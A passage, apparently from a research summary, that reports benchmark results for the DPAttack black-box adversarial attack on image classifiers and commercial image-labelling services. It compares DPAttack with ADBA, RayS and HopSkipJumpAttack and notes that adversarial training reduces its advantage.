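| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 8.0 / 13.0 / 30.0 | 18.0 / 31.5 / 50.5 | 76.5 / 91.0 / 91.5 | 91.0 / 98.0 / 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.0 / 10.0 / 31.0 | 13.5 / 32.5 / 51.0 | 75.0 / 93.0 / 92.0 | 93.5 / 97.0 / 97.0 |

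DPAttack's lead over ADBA is largest at 50 or 100 queries, depending on the network, and on CIFAR-10 it nearly disappears by 500. Much of the early lead comes from starting patterns that fool the network almost immediately. A version with a fixed square size succeeded on 20.5% of images against ResNet-50 within five queries. But Liu and colleagues chose that size for its average success rate, so the dynamic version gives a fairer comparison.

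Within 50 queries on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack fooled ResNet-18 on 27.0% of images, more than RayS or ADBA and not far behind DPAttack.

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services. At an epsilon of 0.05, the dynamic version succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, depending on the service, while ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83%. DPAttack's successful attacks took about 20 queries on average.

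Adversarial training considerably reduces DPAttack's advantage. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack fooled a defended ImageNet network on 48.5% of images, compared with 45.0% for ADBA and 44.5% for RayS. On a defended CIFAR-10 network, the rates were 21.0% for DPAttack, 20.0% for ADBA and 20.5% for RayS, so the best and worst attacks differed by two images out of 200.
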